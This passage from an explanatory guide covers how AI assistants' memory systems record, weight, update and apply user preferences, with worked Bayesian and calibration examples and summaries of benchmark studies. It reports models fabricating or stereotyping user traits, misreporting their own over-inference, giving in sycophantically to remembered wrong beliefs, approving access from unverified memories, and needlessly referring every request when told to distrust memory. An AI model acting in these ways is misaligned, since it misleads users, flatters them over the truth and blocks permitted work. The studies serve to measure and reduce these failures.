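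Two other systems build the third rule into their structure. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores raw evidence separately from claims and lets the answering model treat a claim as fact only if evidence supports it. *Eywa* (2026) treats the original messages as evidence that the system may never alter. Those messages can be sensitive, so the user must still be able to have them deleted. If Dana deletes her chat about sleep, the assistant should also remove the coffee record, because it would have nothing left to check that record against.

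### Measuring the promotion rate

A developer can find out how well these rules are working by comparing stored records with the messages behind them:

1. Pick preference records at random, and find the source messages for each.
2. Mark a record as promoted if it is firmer than its source, if it presents someone else's claim or the assistant's guess as the user's own statement, or if it turns a remark about one occasion into a lasting preference.
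3. Count records with no traceable source separately, because nobody can judge them.
4. Divide the number of promoted records by the number that the reviewers could judge.

The reviewers need a definition of "faithful" that covers whether a remark was hedged and who made it. Reviewers can use the instructions in *MemFail* (2026) to catch errors such as storing "sushi" as "Asian food", but the main criterion is whether a reader can still identify the specific preference. "Avoids coffee" meets that criterion, so a reviewer might pass it even if the user had hedged or someone else had said it.

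A sample gives only an estimate, so the result needs a margin of error. Mao and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and rare errors. If *k* of *n* records are promoted, the promotion rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, and the 95% interval runs between the two values of:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If reviewers check 200 of an assistant's records and find 30 in which a hedged remark or guess was promoted to a fact, the estimated rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. If they check 50 records and find none, the interval still extends to about 7%, so they can't conclude that the assistant never makes this error.

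The formula assumes that the records are independent. Twenty records from one user are not independent, because the same habit of speech may have caused the model's error each time. The simplest remedy is to take one record per user. Zhan and colleagues had a similar problem because they built many test cases from each conversation, so they calculated their margins by resampling whole conversations.

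The audit should also take a sample of hedged remarks and check whether the memory kept them. An assistant that discards everything tentative will have a low promotion rate, but it will also lose the fact that Dana thought about drinking less coffee. Of the 49 combinations that Zhan and colleagues tested, only one had no promotions, and it had stored none of the 350 unendorsed claims.

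## How to set and update confidence in a preference

A confidence score tells an assistant how far to trust a preference, but one number can hide four separate doubts:

- Did the user say it?
- Did they mean it?
- Does it still hold?
- Does it apply here?

The stored messages settle whether Dana said something. The other answers are estimates. Multiplying them gives the chance that the preference should affect the current request, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier answers were yes. In this invented example, the assistant is ordering a dinner that may be for Dana's brother, and then a drink for Dana some months after her remark about coffee:

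| | "Is vegetarian", for the dinner | "Is cutting back on coffee", for the drink |
|---|---|---|
| Did she say it? | Yes | Only that she might |
| Did she mean it? | 95% | 60% |
| Does it still hold? | 95% | 60% |
| Does it apply here? | 40% | 100% |
| Combined | 36% | 36% |

Although the combined figures are the same, the doubt about dinner disappears once the assistant knows who will eat it, while the doubt about coffee depends on what Dana decided.

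Because the user never stated an inferred preference, the second question becomes whether the assistant has correctly explained what the user did. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, point out that a predicted preference can rest on this user's history or on what similar people tend to want, and the prediction alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether the user's choices really vary or the assistant has seen too few of them. If Dana picked the cheaper hotel on one of two trips, the best estimate of how often she does so is 50%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 9% to 91%. If she picked it on 20 of 40 trips, the estimate is the same but the range narrows to 35% to 65%. More data would help in the first case, but in the second Dana probably has no fixed preference.

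An and colleagues suggest that an assistant should explain what a guess is based on, such as the user's choices on the last three workdays, instead of saying "I am 72% confident". They haven't tested the idea on users.

### Updating a guess with odds

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies them:

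new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The ratio in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

Suppose the assistant starts with a 30% chance that Dana prefers cheap hotels when she pays for herself. The odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that a request for a hotel under $120 is twice as likely from someone with that preference as from someone without it. Each such request doubles the odds, so three requests raise them to 3.43, a probability of about 77%.

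But her employer's cap made two of those requests equally likely either way, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and change nothing. Only the Lisbon request counts, and it raises the odds to 0.86, or about 46%. (If her employer had allowed $200 and she had still asked for $120, those requests would have been evidence after all.)

Now suppose Dana says "I like comfort when I'm paying", which is ten times likelier if the guess is false. That divides the odds by ten:

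| Evidence counted | Odds | Confidence in "prefers cheap hotels" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 30% |
| All three requests | 3.43 | 77% |
| The Lisbon request only | 0.86 | 46% |
| All three requests, then the remark about comfort | 0.34 | 26% |
| The Lisbon request, then the remark about comfort | 0.09 | 8% |

One sentence from Dana outweighs all three requests, because dividing by ten more than cancels multiplying by eight. An assistant that had also noticed the cap would have almost abandoned the guess. Either way, the assistant should also save her remark as a stated preference, since she said more than that an old guess was wrong.

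The starting figure matters a great deal when there is little evidence. It might come from the share of travellers who prefer cheap hotels, if anyone has measured that:

| Starting confidence | After the Lisbon request | After three independent requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 30% | 46% | 77% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |

After one request, the assistant's confidence still mostly reflects what it assumed about people in general, so a designer should treat the 46% as a rough guide, especially since the likelihood ratio of 2 is also a guess.

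### Repeated evidence

Multiplying the likelihood ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. If Dana sends the Lisbon request three times because the app keeps crashing, the assistant has still learned about only one trip. Counting all three messages would raise its confidence to 77% when it should stay at 46%.

Evidence that is partly related to earlier evidence should count for less than independent evidence. Suppose Dana books another cheap hotel in the same month, while she is saving for a new boiler. Saving for the boiler might explain both bookings, so the second might have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 2. It would then raise the assistant's confidence from 46% to 51%, rather than 63%.

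*Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes a memory system that tracked a user's opinion of coffee's taste over 30 observations. The system combined remarks such as "good mouthfeel", "distinct bitterness" and "satisfying" into one positive memory with a confidence of 0.86. Those three remarks, if made by one person about the same cup, would be closer to one opinion than to three.

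The same problem arises when several AI agents report on a user. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents sharing a model, a tool or a source may provide much less independent information than the number of their messages suggests. An assistant's suggestions can also lead to behaviour that the assistant later counts as evidence of a preference.

### An early method from television

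Recommender systems faced this problem well before AI assistants did. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a system that recommended television programmes using only what people had watched. They noted that a person may buy something as a gift or fall asleep in front of the television, and that a viewer may watch a favourite film only once but tune in every week to a series they merely like. The number of viewings is therefore a better measure of how sure the system can be that someone likes a programme than of how much they like it.

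Their method therefore gives each viewer and programme two values. The preference *p* is 1 if the viewer has watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The confidence *c* depends on *r*, the number of times they have watched it:

*c* = 1 + *αr*

The constant *α* sets how quickly confidence grows, and the researchers found that 40 worked well:

| Viewing | *r* | Preference *p* | Confidence *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
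| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Watched half of it | 0.5 | 1 | 21 |
| Watched once | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Watched five times | 5 | 1 | 201 |

The system learns by adjusting its predictions to reduce the total of *c* × (*p* − prediction)². If a prediction is wrong by 0.4, the penalty is 0.16 for a programme the viewer has never watched and about 32 for one they have watched five times. The system therefore prioritises matching well-supported preferences. It gives little weight to the absence of viewing because the person may not have known about the programme.

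Hu and colleagues tested the approach on about 300,000 set-top boxes, using a logarithmic version of the formula because some boxes had recorded the same programme hundreds of times. They ranked programmes for each household and checked where those it watched for the first time the following week appeared in the list. A perfect system would put them near 0%, the top of the list, and random guessing would average 50%. The average was 13.4% when the system treated viewing counts as preferences, 10.5% when it used only the yes-or-no preferences, and 8.6% when it used both preference and confidence.

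They also discounted repeated evidence from a television that stayed on the same channel for hours, because the viewer might have left the room. They halved the weight of the third programme in a row and cut the fifth to about 2% of its full weight.

However, *c* is a weight, not a probability, and more viewing can only raise it. Dana's three requests would give "prefers cheap hotels" a weight of 121 whether she or her employer was paying. An assistant can often do better because Dana can tell it about her employer's cap.

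### How fast confidence should fade

A user's circumstances can change without the user mentioning it, as *STALE* (2026) points out, so an assistant should become less sure of a record as time passes, at a rate that depends on the kind of record. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) sorts the facts in its tests partly by how long they stay valid. Stable facts, such as a profession, last from 90 days to ten years. Transient ones, such as today's lunch, last one to ten days. Contested facts, such as a current project, keep changing. Routines are the largest group, at 42%. Each observation of a routine is valid for only two to 21 days, but the same observation keeps recurring, so a system should add up the evidence.

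A simple way to make confidence fade is to give each kind of record a half-life:

confidence after time *t* = *b* + (*c*₀ − *b*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *c*₀ is the confidence at the start, *h* is the half-life, and *b* is how likely the claim would be for someone the assistant knew nothing about. Confidence should fall towards *b* and not towards zero, because an old remark about being vegetarian doesn't make a person less likely than a stranger to be vegetarian. With invented figures, three records about Dana might fade like this:

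| Record | Half-life | *b* | At the start | After a week | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is vegetarian | 5 years | 5% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Is redoing her kitchen | 3 months | 0% | 95% | 90% | 24% |
| Is feeling stressed | 1 day | 20% | 90% | 21% | 20% |

If a project has a known end date, the assistant should use that date instead. New evidence can also change confidence suddenly. Suppose Dana orders salmon for herself after six months, and she is twenty times more likely to do this if she is no longer vegetarian than if she still is. The assistant's confidence in "is vegetarian" should drop from 92% to about 37%.

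*Fortunate Recall* (2026) uses much shorter half-lives: 19 days for facts about identity, 12 for projects, 6 for preferences and habits, and 4 for practical arrangements. At that rate, a preference keeps only 3% of its weight after a month. This may be reasonable for deciding which memories to bring up first, but it would be a poor estimate of whether they are still true, since few people who say they are vegetarian stop within a month.

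### Whether language models update sensibly

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make these adjustments by themselves, using a flight-booking task. An invented user had fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user wanted. The study compared the model's recommendations with those of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

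Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, matched the program's recommendations about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. Training it on the flights users actually wanted raised this to 69%, and training it on the program's recommendations raised it to 84%. Those recommendations were sometimes wrong, but they gave the model examples of sensible guesses based on little evidence.

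Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. When the models watched a series of coin flips, the smaller ones changed their estimates too little, while the larger ones often became too confident. In another test, the models read up to 50 film ratings and had to work out which of four types of viewer had given them. The larger models were better at this, but their predictions of how the viewer would rate a new film were further from the ideal answer than those of the smallest models. (The ideal answer used more detailed information than the models had, so some gap was inevitable.)

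All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, a designer doesn't need to rely on a model for arithmetic. The model can judge whether Dana's employer was paying, and ordinary software can multiply the odds.

### How often models say more than they know

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often models make unsupported claims about users, which it calls over-inference. Its test, MirageBench, contains 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes. A model sees only three facts about a person, for example that they work as a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and have a cat called Pixel. It then carries out six tasks, including choosing a birthday present and describing the person's home.

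Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out every claim about the person and placed it in one of four categories:

- **Grounded** claims restate what the person said.
- **Reasonable** claims go one common-sense step further, such as calling someone who is still watching anime at 4 a.m. a possible night owl.
- **Stereotype** claims rely on a group the person belongs to, such as giving a software engineer a modern, functional apartment.
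- **Fabricated** claims have no support at all.

The last two count as over-inference, even when the guess matches the hidden profile. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

Across 143,616 claims, the twelve models over-inferred between 35% and 49% of the time. The task made a larger difference:

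| Task | Over-inference |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 58% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 40% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 39% |
| Write a dating profile | 29% |
| Choose a birthday present | 27% |

(The abstract puts the highest figure at 59%.) These rates would be alarming in an assistant's memory, but some of the tasks practically require invention. Someone who asks an assistant to describe a home it has never seen is inviting a guess, and a recommendation letter needs details to praise. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and mark each item as stated or inferred, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. The danger is that an assistant might save a detail invented for a letter as a fact about the user.

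Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which twelve models each updated a memory over eight rounds of conversation with two invented people. The number of inferred attributes rose steadily for nine of the models, by about 5 to 15 a round. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 attributes to 125, and the model dropped only 0.4% of them from one round to the next. GPT-5.4-nano replaced most of its memory each round and ended with about as many attributes as it started with.

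The instructions encouraged this growth by telling the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But the researchers never saw a model remove a guess for that reason. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a person who later described their first leisure trip to a big city. The pilot included only two people, so it can't show how quickly guesses build up in real use.

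### Whether models know when they are guessing

An assistant could ask its model to check its own claims before saving them. Sun and colleagues tried this, and the models that reported the least over-inference tended to be the ones in which the judge found the most. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, while the judge classed 49% of them that way, the highest share. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. Even so, a developer shouldn't choose a model because it reports little over-inference.

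Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Depending on the model, the self-check gave a worse answer a higher over-inference rate than a better one 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An assistant could use such a check to decide which of its guesses to examine first.

Research on other tasks has also found overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence scores could help rank their actions but were too high to use as probabilities without correction. Asking for a number may make overconfidence worse. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a numerical rating.

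There is less work on confidence about users. *Conf-Profile* (2025), which infers attributes such as age and life stage, found that its model's confidence scores were so unevenly distributed that they needed calibrating. Shaikh and colleagues' software is an encouraging exception, because nearly all the error in its confidence scores came from being too cautious.

### Checking confidence against users' answers

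Confidence is well calibrated if the assistant is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. To check this, a developer can pick guesses at random, ask the users whether they are true, and group the answers by the assistant's confidence. The question should be neutral, such as "When you pay for a hotel yourself, do you prefer to save money or have more comfort?", because people may agree to "You like cheap hotels, right?" without thinking. An invented set of 200 answers might look like this:

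| Assistant's confidence | Guesses | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% |

The assistant is overconfident, especially at the top. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) defines as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is:

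(40/200) × 0.05 + (60/200) × 0.10 + (100/200) × 0.18 = 0.13

This measure has a blind spot. An assistant that gave every guess the overall average of 63% would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores would be useless for telling good guesses from bad ones. The Brier score, which Shaikh and colleagues used to test their software, covers both problems, and a developer can split it into three parts:

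Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the confidence in each group is from the share confirmed, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of guesses that were right. For the 200 answers, the sum is 0.020 − 0.011 + 0.233 = 0.242. Giving every guess a confidence of 63% would score 0.233, which is slightly better than the assistant's confidence scores currently do.

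Software can fix much of this by replacing 90% with 72%, 70% with 60% and 50% with 45%. That lowers the reliability term to zero and the score to 0.222, though the developer should confirm the improvement on new answers. This correction cannot improve resolution, which requires better evidence or a better judge of that evidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was poor in both reliability and resolution, and that a small program that read the models' internal states did better on both.

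### Why the users who answer may mislead

Many users will ignore the question, and those who answer may not be typical. Suppose an assistant is 80% confident in each of 200 guesses, but only 120 are right. Half the users with a correct guess tap "yes", since that takes a second, but only a fifth of those with a wrong guess correct it. The developer receives 60 confirmations and 16 corrections. Because 79% of the answers are confirmations, the assistant looks almost perfectly calibrated, although only 60% of its guesses are right.

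The bias can also run the other way if wrong guesses annoy people into replying. Users who switched memory off because it kept getting them wrong won't be in the sample. If the assistant asks only about guesses it already doubts, the answers don't show how accurate its guesses are when it would act without asking.

A developer should therefore report how many people didn't answer, which in the example is 124 of the 200 users. If the assistant's guesses about them were all wrong, its accuracy across all 200 would be 30%, and if they were all right, it would be 92%. To narrow that range, the developer can follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply and make it as easy to say "no" or "it depends" as to say "yes". The assistant should never count silence as confirmation, so if Dana ignores a question about cheap hotels, its confidence should stay where it was.

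## How to use stored preferences in an answer

Dana asks for dinner ideas, and the assistant's memory contains a preference Dana stated in March, one the assistant inferred in May, and several orders from last week. Even if the assistant knows how far to trust each record, it still needs a way to decide which one to follow when they conflict.

### Which record should win

The assistant should first set aside any record that has no bearing on the request. If the remaining ones conflict, it should follow them in this order:

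1. The current request
2. Standing statements, within their scope
3. Guesses the user has confirmed
4. Guesses the user has not confirmed

The current request comes first because it is Dana's newest statement and the only one about this occasion. If she asks for a steak recipe, the assistant should give her one, since she may be cooking for her brother. Her standing statements come next because she chose the words and can expect the assistant to remember them. A guess she has confirmed comes third because the assistant suggested it and she only agreed. An unconfirmed guess comes last because she may never have seen it or had a chance to object.

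The assistant can still use lower-ranked records when a user leaves out a detail. If Dana asks for a hotel in Porto and doesn't mention price, the assistant can start from its records. But a request often implies requirements that the user doesn't state. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The user doesn't mention rhythm, but the purpose of the request rules out fast tracks.

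OpenAI's guidance for developers of personalised agents uses a similar order. The user's latest message overrides everything, notes about the current session override long-term notes, and newer notes override older ones. This works well if the memory holds only what users have stated. If it also holds guesses, ranking by date would let a guess from May that the user likes steak override the user's statement in March that they are vegetarian.

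The order applies to Dana's preferences, not to her factual claims. If she has said that coffee stunts children's growth, the assistant can remember that she believes it but shouldn't repeat the claim to her as a fact.

### An old statement against recent behaviour

Suppose Dana said in March that she was vegetarian but has ordered chicken six times since September. Stated preferences rank above inferred ones only while the assistant still believes them, and six chicken meals cast doubt on this one. But the assistant shouldn't silently replace her statement, because a flatmate may be using her account. It should ask: "You told me in March that you're vegetarian, but your recent orders include chicken. Do you still want vegetarian suggestions?" Until she answers, vegetarian dishes are the safer choice, because she can eat them either way.

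Models often fail to notice such conflicts. In *SubtleMemory*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) scattered related memories through long conversation histories and asked questions that depended on how the memories fitted together. When GPT-5.4 was given exactly the conversations it needed, it answered 94.6% of questions correctly if the memories differed in time or context, but only 68.7% if they contradicted each other. When it relied instead on memories stored and retrieved by each of eleven systems, its best score on contradictions was 50.4%.

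An outdated preference can make answers worse even when the assistant also retrieves the current one. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model using Mem0 answered 53% of questions correctly when it retrieved only the updated preference, and 26% when it retrieved both versions. If the memory already marks a preference as replaced, ordinary software can leave it out of what the model reads. Dana's case is harder because nobody has told the assistant that anything changed.

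### Acting on a guess, asking about it or ignoring it

Whether to act on a guess depends on its confidence and on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a wrong guess costs 10 and a question costs 1, in whatever units measure Dana's annoyance. If the assistant's confidence is *p*, acting on the guess has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − *p*). This is less than 1 only when *p* is above 90%. In general, acting beats asking when:

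*p* > 1 − (cost of a question ÷ cost of a wrong guess)

Ignoring the guess also has a cost if the guess is right. Dana might get a generic list of hotels and have to ask again for cheaper ones. If that costs 2, ignoring the guess has an expected cost of 2*p*:

| Confidence in the guess | Act | Ask | Ignore | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 | 1 | 0.6 | Ignore |
| 46% | 5.4 | 1 | 0.9 | Ignore, narrowly |
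| 70% | 3.0 | 1 | 1.4 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | Act |

Under these assumptions, the assistant should ignore guesses below 50%, ask about those between 50% and 90%, and act on those above 90%. The guess that Dana prefers cheap hotels is at 46% after the Lisbon request, just below the threshold for asking, so the assistant should ignore it.

The calculation assumes the confidence figures are accurate. If only 72% of the guesses an assistant gives 90% confidence are right, acting on one leads to an average loss of 2.8, nearly three times the loss from asking.

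Each additional question in a conversation annoys the user more. Suppose the second question carries a penalty of 2. Without asking, the assistant does best by acting on guesses that are more than 83% likely to be right and ignoring the rest, which leads to an average loss of at most about 1.7. A second question is therefore never worthwhile at that penalty, so the assistant should save its one question for the guess where the answer would help most. Too many questions can also make the answers less reliable, because a tired user may say "sure" to everything and confirm bad guesses.

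The penalty for a wrong guess varies a lot between tasks. If the assistant is suggesting recipes and Dana can skip one she doesn't like, the penalty might be only 1, so the assistant should never ask and should use any guess it is more than 33% confident in. For a non-refundable booking, the penalty might be 200, so it should ask unless it is more than 99.5% confident.

An allergy reverses the usual balance. Suppose Dana has twice asked for cakes without nuts, and the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that she is allergic. A needless nut-free meal does 2 units of harm, asking her does 1, and ignoring a real allergy does 1,000. The expected harm is then 1.9 for avoiding nuts, 1 for asking, and 50 for ignoring the guess. The assistant should ask, even though the guess is weak and ranks last in the order of precedence. But if Dana has said she is allergic to nuts, the assistant should never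 stop avoiding them because it noticed her ordering a brownie.

An assistant can also let a preference influence an answer without letting it decide the answer. Feng and colleagues separate preferences that should "dominate" an answer from those that should only "support" it. When Dana orders her own lunch, "is vegetarian" should dominate, so every suggestion is meat-free. A guess that she prefers cheap hotels should at most support the answer, by adding a few cheaper hotels to a mixed list. If the guess is wrong, she can still choose one of the others.

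### Saying that an answer rests on a guess

An assistant should mention a guess about the user's preferences when the guess has changed the answer in a way the user might not notice. If Dana sees only budget hotels, she can't tell that the assistant left out the rest. The assistant should also mention any guess that affects a purchase before it spends her money. It doesn't need to explain why it suggested a restaurant in her own city.

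The wording should match the kind of record:

| What the answer rests on | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| An old statement | "You told me in March that you're vegetarian, so I've left out meat dishes." |
| A confirmed guess | "I've kept the price down, since you agreed that you usually prefer that." |
| An unconfirmed guess | "I've started with cheaper hotels, but that's a guess from your Lisbon trip. What's your budget?" |
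| A guess about health | "Does anyone who's eating have a food allergy?" |

By asking Dana about allergies, the assistant can get the information without revealing what it suspects, which matters if someone else can see her screen. It should avoid saying "As a budget traveller, you'll love this place", because that presents a guess as something they both know.

These notes should be short and rare. Feng and colleagues count needless repetition of a user's preferences as an error in its own right, and users would probably also object to hearing "since you're vegetarian" ten times.

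### Preferences that turn up where they don't belong

Over-personalisation means applying a remembered preference where it doesn't belong. To measure it, Feng and colleagues built RPEval, a benchmark that pairs everyday requests with preferences and has a final test set of 953 human-checked cases. The task is to decide whether each preference should dominate the answer, support it or be ignored. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, human annotators chose correctly 86% of the time. Four models did so 6% to 38% of the time (GPT-5 scored 12%), despite instructions to judge whether each memory applied.

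Four models are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1 (28%) and DeepSeek-V3 (38%), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models, including newer ones. Each of 500 test cases gives the model an average of ten memories and a request. In 200 cases, memories from one part of the user's life are irrelevant to a question about another. In another 200, the memories contain beliefs or traits that might tempt the model to agree with the user. The remaining 100 check whether the model uses memories that would help:

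| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Gave in to the user's beliefs | Missed some or all of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The first two columns overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 almost never used an irrelevant memory but missed helpful ones far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

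When a request concerned someone else in a similar situation, the models often applied the user's traits to that person, with an average failure rate of 45%. This type of failure would affect Dana's brother.

Memory systems make matters worse by retrieving too much. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test cases for 20 users, covering irrelevant personal details, repetitive answers and excessive agreement. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 out of 100 with no memory, 56.0 when it looked up passages from past conversations, and 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises them. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model with no memory can't bring up an irrelevant one. But the systems retrieved memories even for questions that had nothing to do with the user, and the models gave the memories more than twice as much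 attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

That study tested older models than PersistBench did, so the size of the drop may no longer apply. But the retrieval problem doesn't depend on the model that writes the answer, because a system that always returns the ten closest records will do so even when none is relevant.

### Agreeing with what the user once said

A stored opinion can also make a model less willing to disagree. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question with a known right answer. They measured how often models that had answered correctly without any history then switched to the user's wrong answer.

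On moral questions where most people agree, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it could read the full earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it read Mem0's records of it instead. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

Mem0's records tended to keep the user's opinion and lose the assistant's objections to it. With Mem0, the switching rate was 43.7% when the simulated assistant had supported the user and 42.1% when it had pushed back. With Zep, pushing back lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell much further, from 42.1% to 6.9%.

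Memory can also help a model that starts out wrong. When the user was right, models corrected between 72% and 87% of their mistakes on the moral questions. The models seem to follow the record whether the user is right or wrong, which is appropriate for Dana's taste in food but not for her views on a factual question.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using real conversations. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit forum posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

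They compared advice given with no history, with a student's full conversations and with a short profile that a model had written from them. The table shows the increases estimated by their statistical model:

| Model | Rate with no history | Increase with full conversations | Increase with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 points | 45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 points | 33 points |
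| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 points | 16 points |

GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, started at 41% and showed no significant change with either. For the three models in the table, the short profile did more harm than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the profile's contents. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by changing the instruction, without changing the memory.

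Misleading memories can also make answers to factual questions less accurate. Xiang and colleagues tested seven memory systems with two models. The stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 74% of factual questions correctly without memory, but only 56% to 63% when a memory system supplied a misleading belief from the user's past. Better retrieval wouldn't fix most such errors. With three of the systems and the smaller Qwen model, about 61% of all errors in the benchmark came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

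### Why telling models to be careful isn't enough

Telling the model to use memory only where appropriate helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Xiang and colleagues tested this instruction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the user's old opinion conflicted with the evidence, the instruction improved results by 31.6% for a model reading the full conversations. But it lowered scores by 13% to 21% on tasks where the model should have personalised its answer. Following up with "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average scores in all four set-ups tested by 9.9% to 27.7%.

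Filtering the memories involves the same trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that were close enough in meaning to the request. A strict filter cut the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to zero, but it raised the failure rate on helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories cut the use of irrelevant memories to 31% and raised the failure rate on helpful ones from 19% to 27%, but hardly affected excessive agreement. Hu and colleagues also found that the fixes that reduced over-personalisation most tended to make models worse at recalling facts about the user.

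Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve a prompt based on examples of failures. The resulting prompt tells the model to sort memories as directly relevant, contextually relevant or irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. These more specific instructions gave a better balance than telling the model to ignore memories by default.

Feng and colleagues had some success by making the model reason about why the user worded a request as they did. For each possible use of a preference, the model predicts how a user who wanted that would have phrased the request and compares this with the actual wording. For example, someone who wanted drum music to fall asleep to would probably have said so. The model also ranks the uses by how plausible they are for this user, and the method picks the one with the best combined rank.

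This method handled every preference correctly in 73% of the failure cases collected from a commercial assistant, compared with 48% for the standard prompt. A simple reminder to check whether memories applied lowered the score to 13%. On RPEval's own cases with several preferences, the method got everything right only 24% of the time, compared with 1% for the standard prompt.

### Whether models pay attention to labels

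The strongest objection to labelling guesses is that the answering model may not act on the labels. Kwon tested this with an agent that decides what a colleague may access, using a remembered clearance level that was too high. The agent could approve a request, refuse it or refer it to someone else. Kwon then added a note saying that the clearance had never been checked:

| Model | Wrong approvals, no label | Wrong approvals, "unverified" label | Needless referrals when a labelled memory was correct |
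|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The label helped the two Claude models a good deal, but it also made them refer many requests they could have decided themselves. It did nothing to stop wrong approvals by GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

A stronger instruction, not to trust the memory and to refer any decision that depended on it, stopped the wrong approvals on every model. But the agents then referred every request, even when the memory was correct. An assistant with a similar instruction might ask Dana whether she is still vegetarian every time she wants a recipe.

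Naming the source didn't help much either. When the record said that "a user states" the colleague had the higher clearance, four of the five models approved about as many requests as when it stated this as fact. They also accepted a record that falsely cited an official system. Haiku was the exception. Its wrong approvals fell from 81% to 47% when the record attributed the claim to a user. The models responded mainly to how confident the wording sounded. This is a problem for any design that relies on putting the word "inferred" beside a firm claim.

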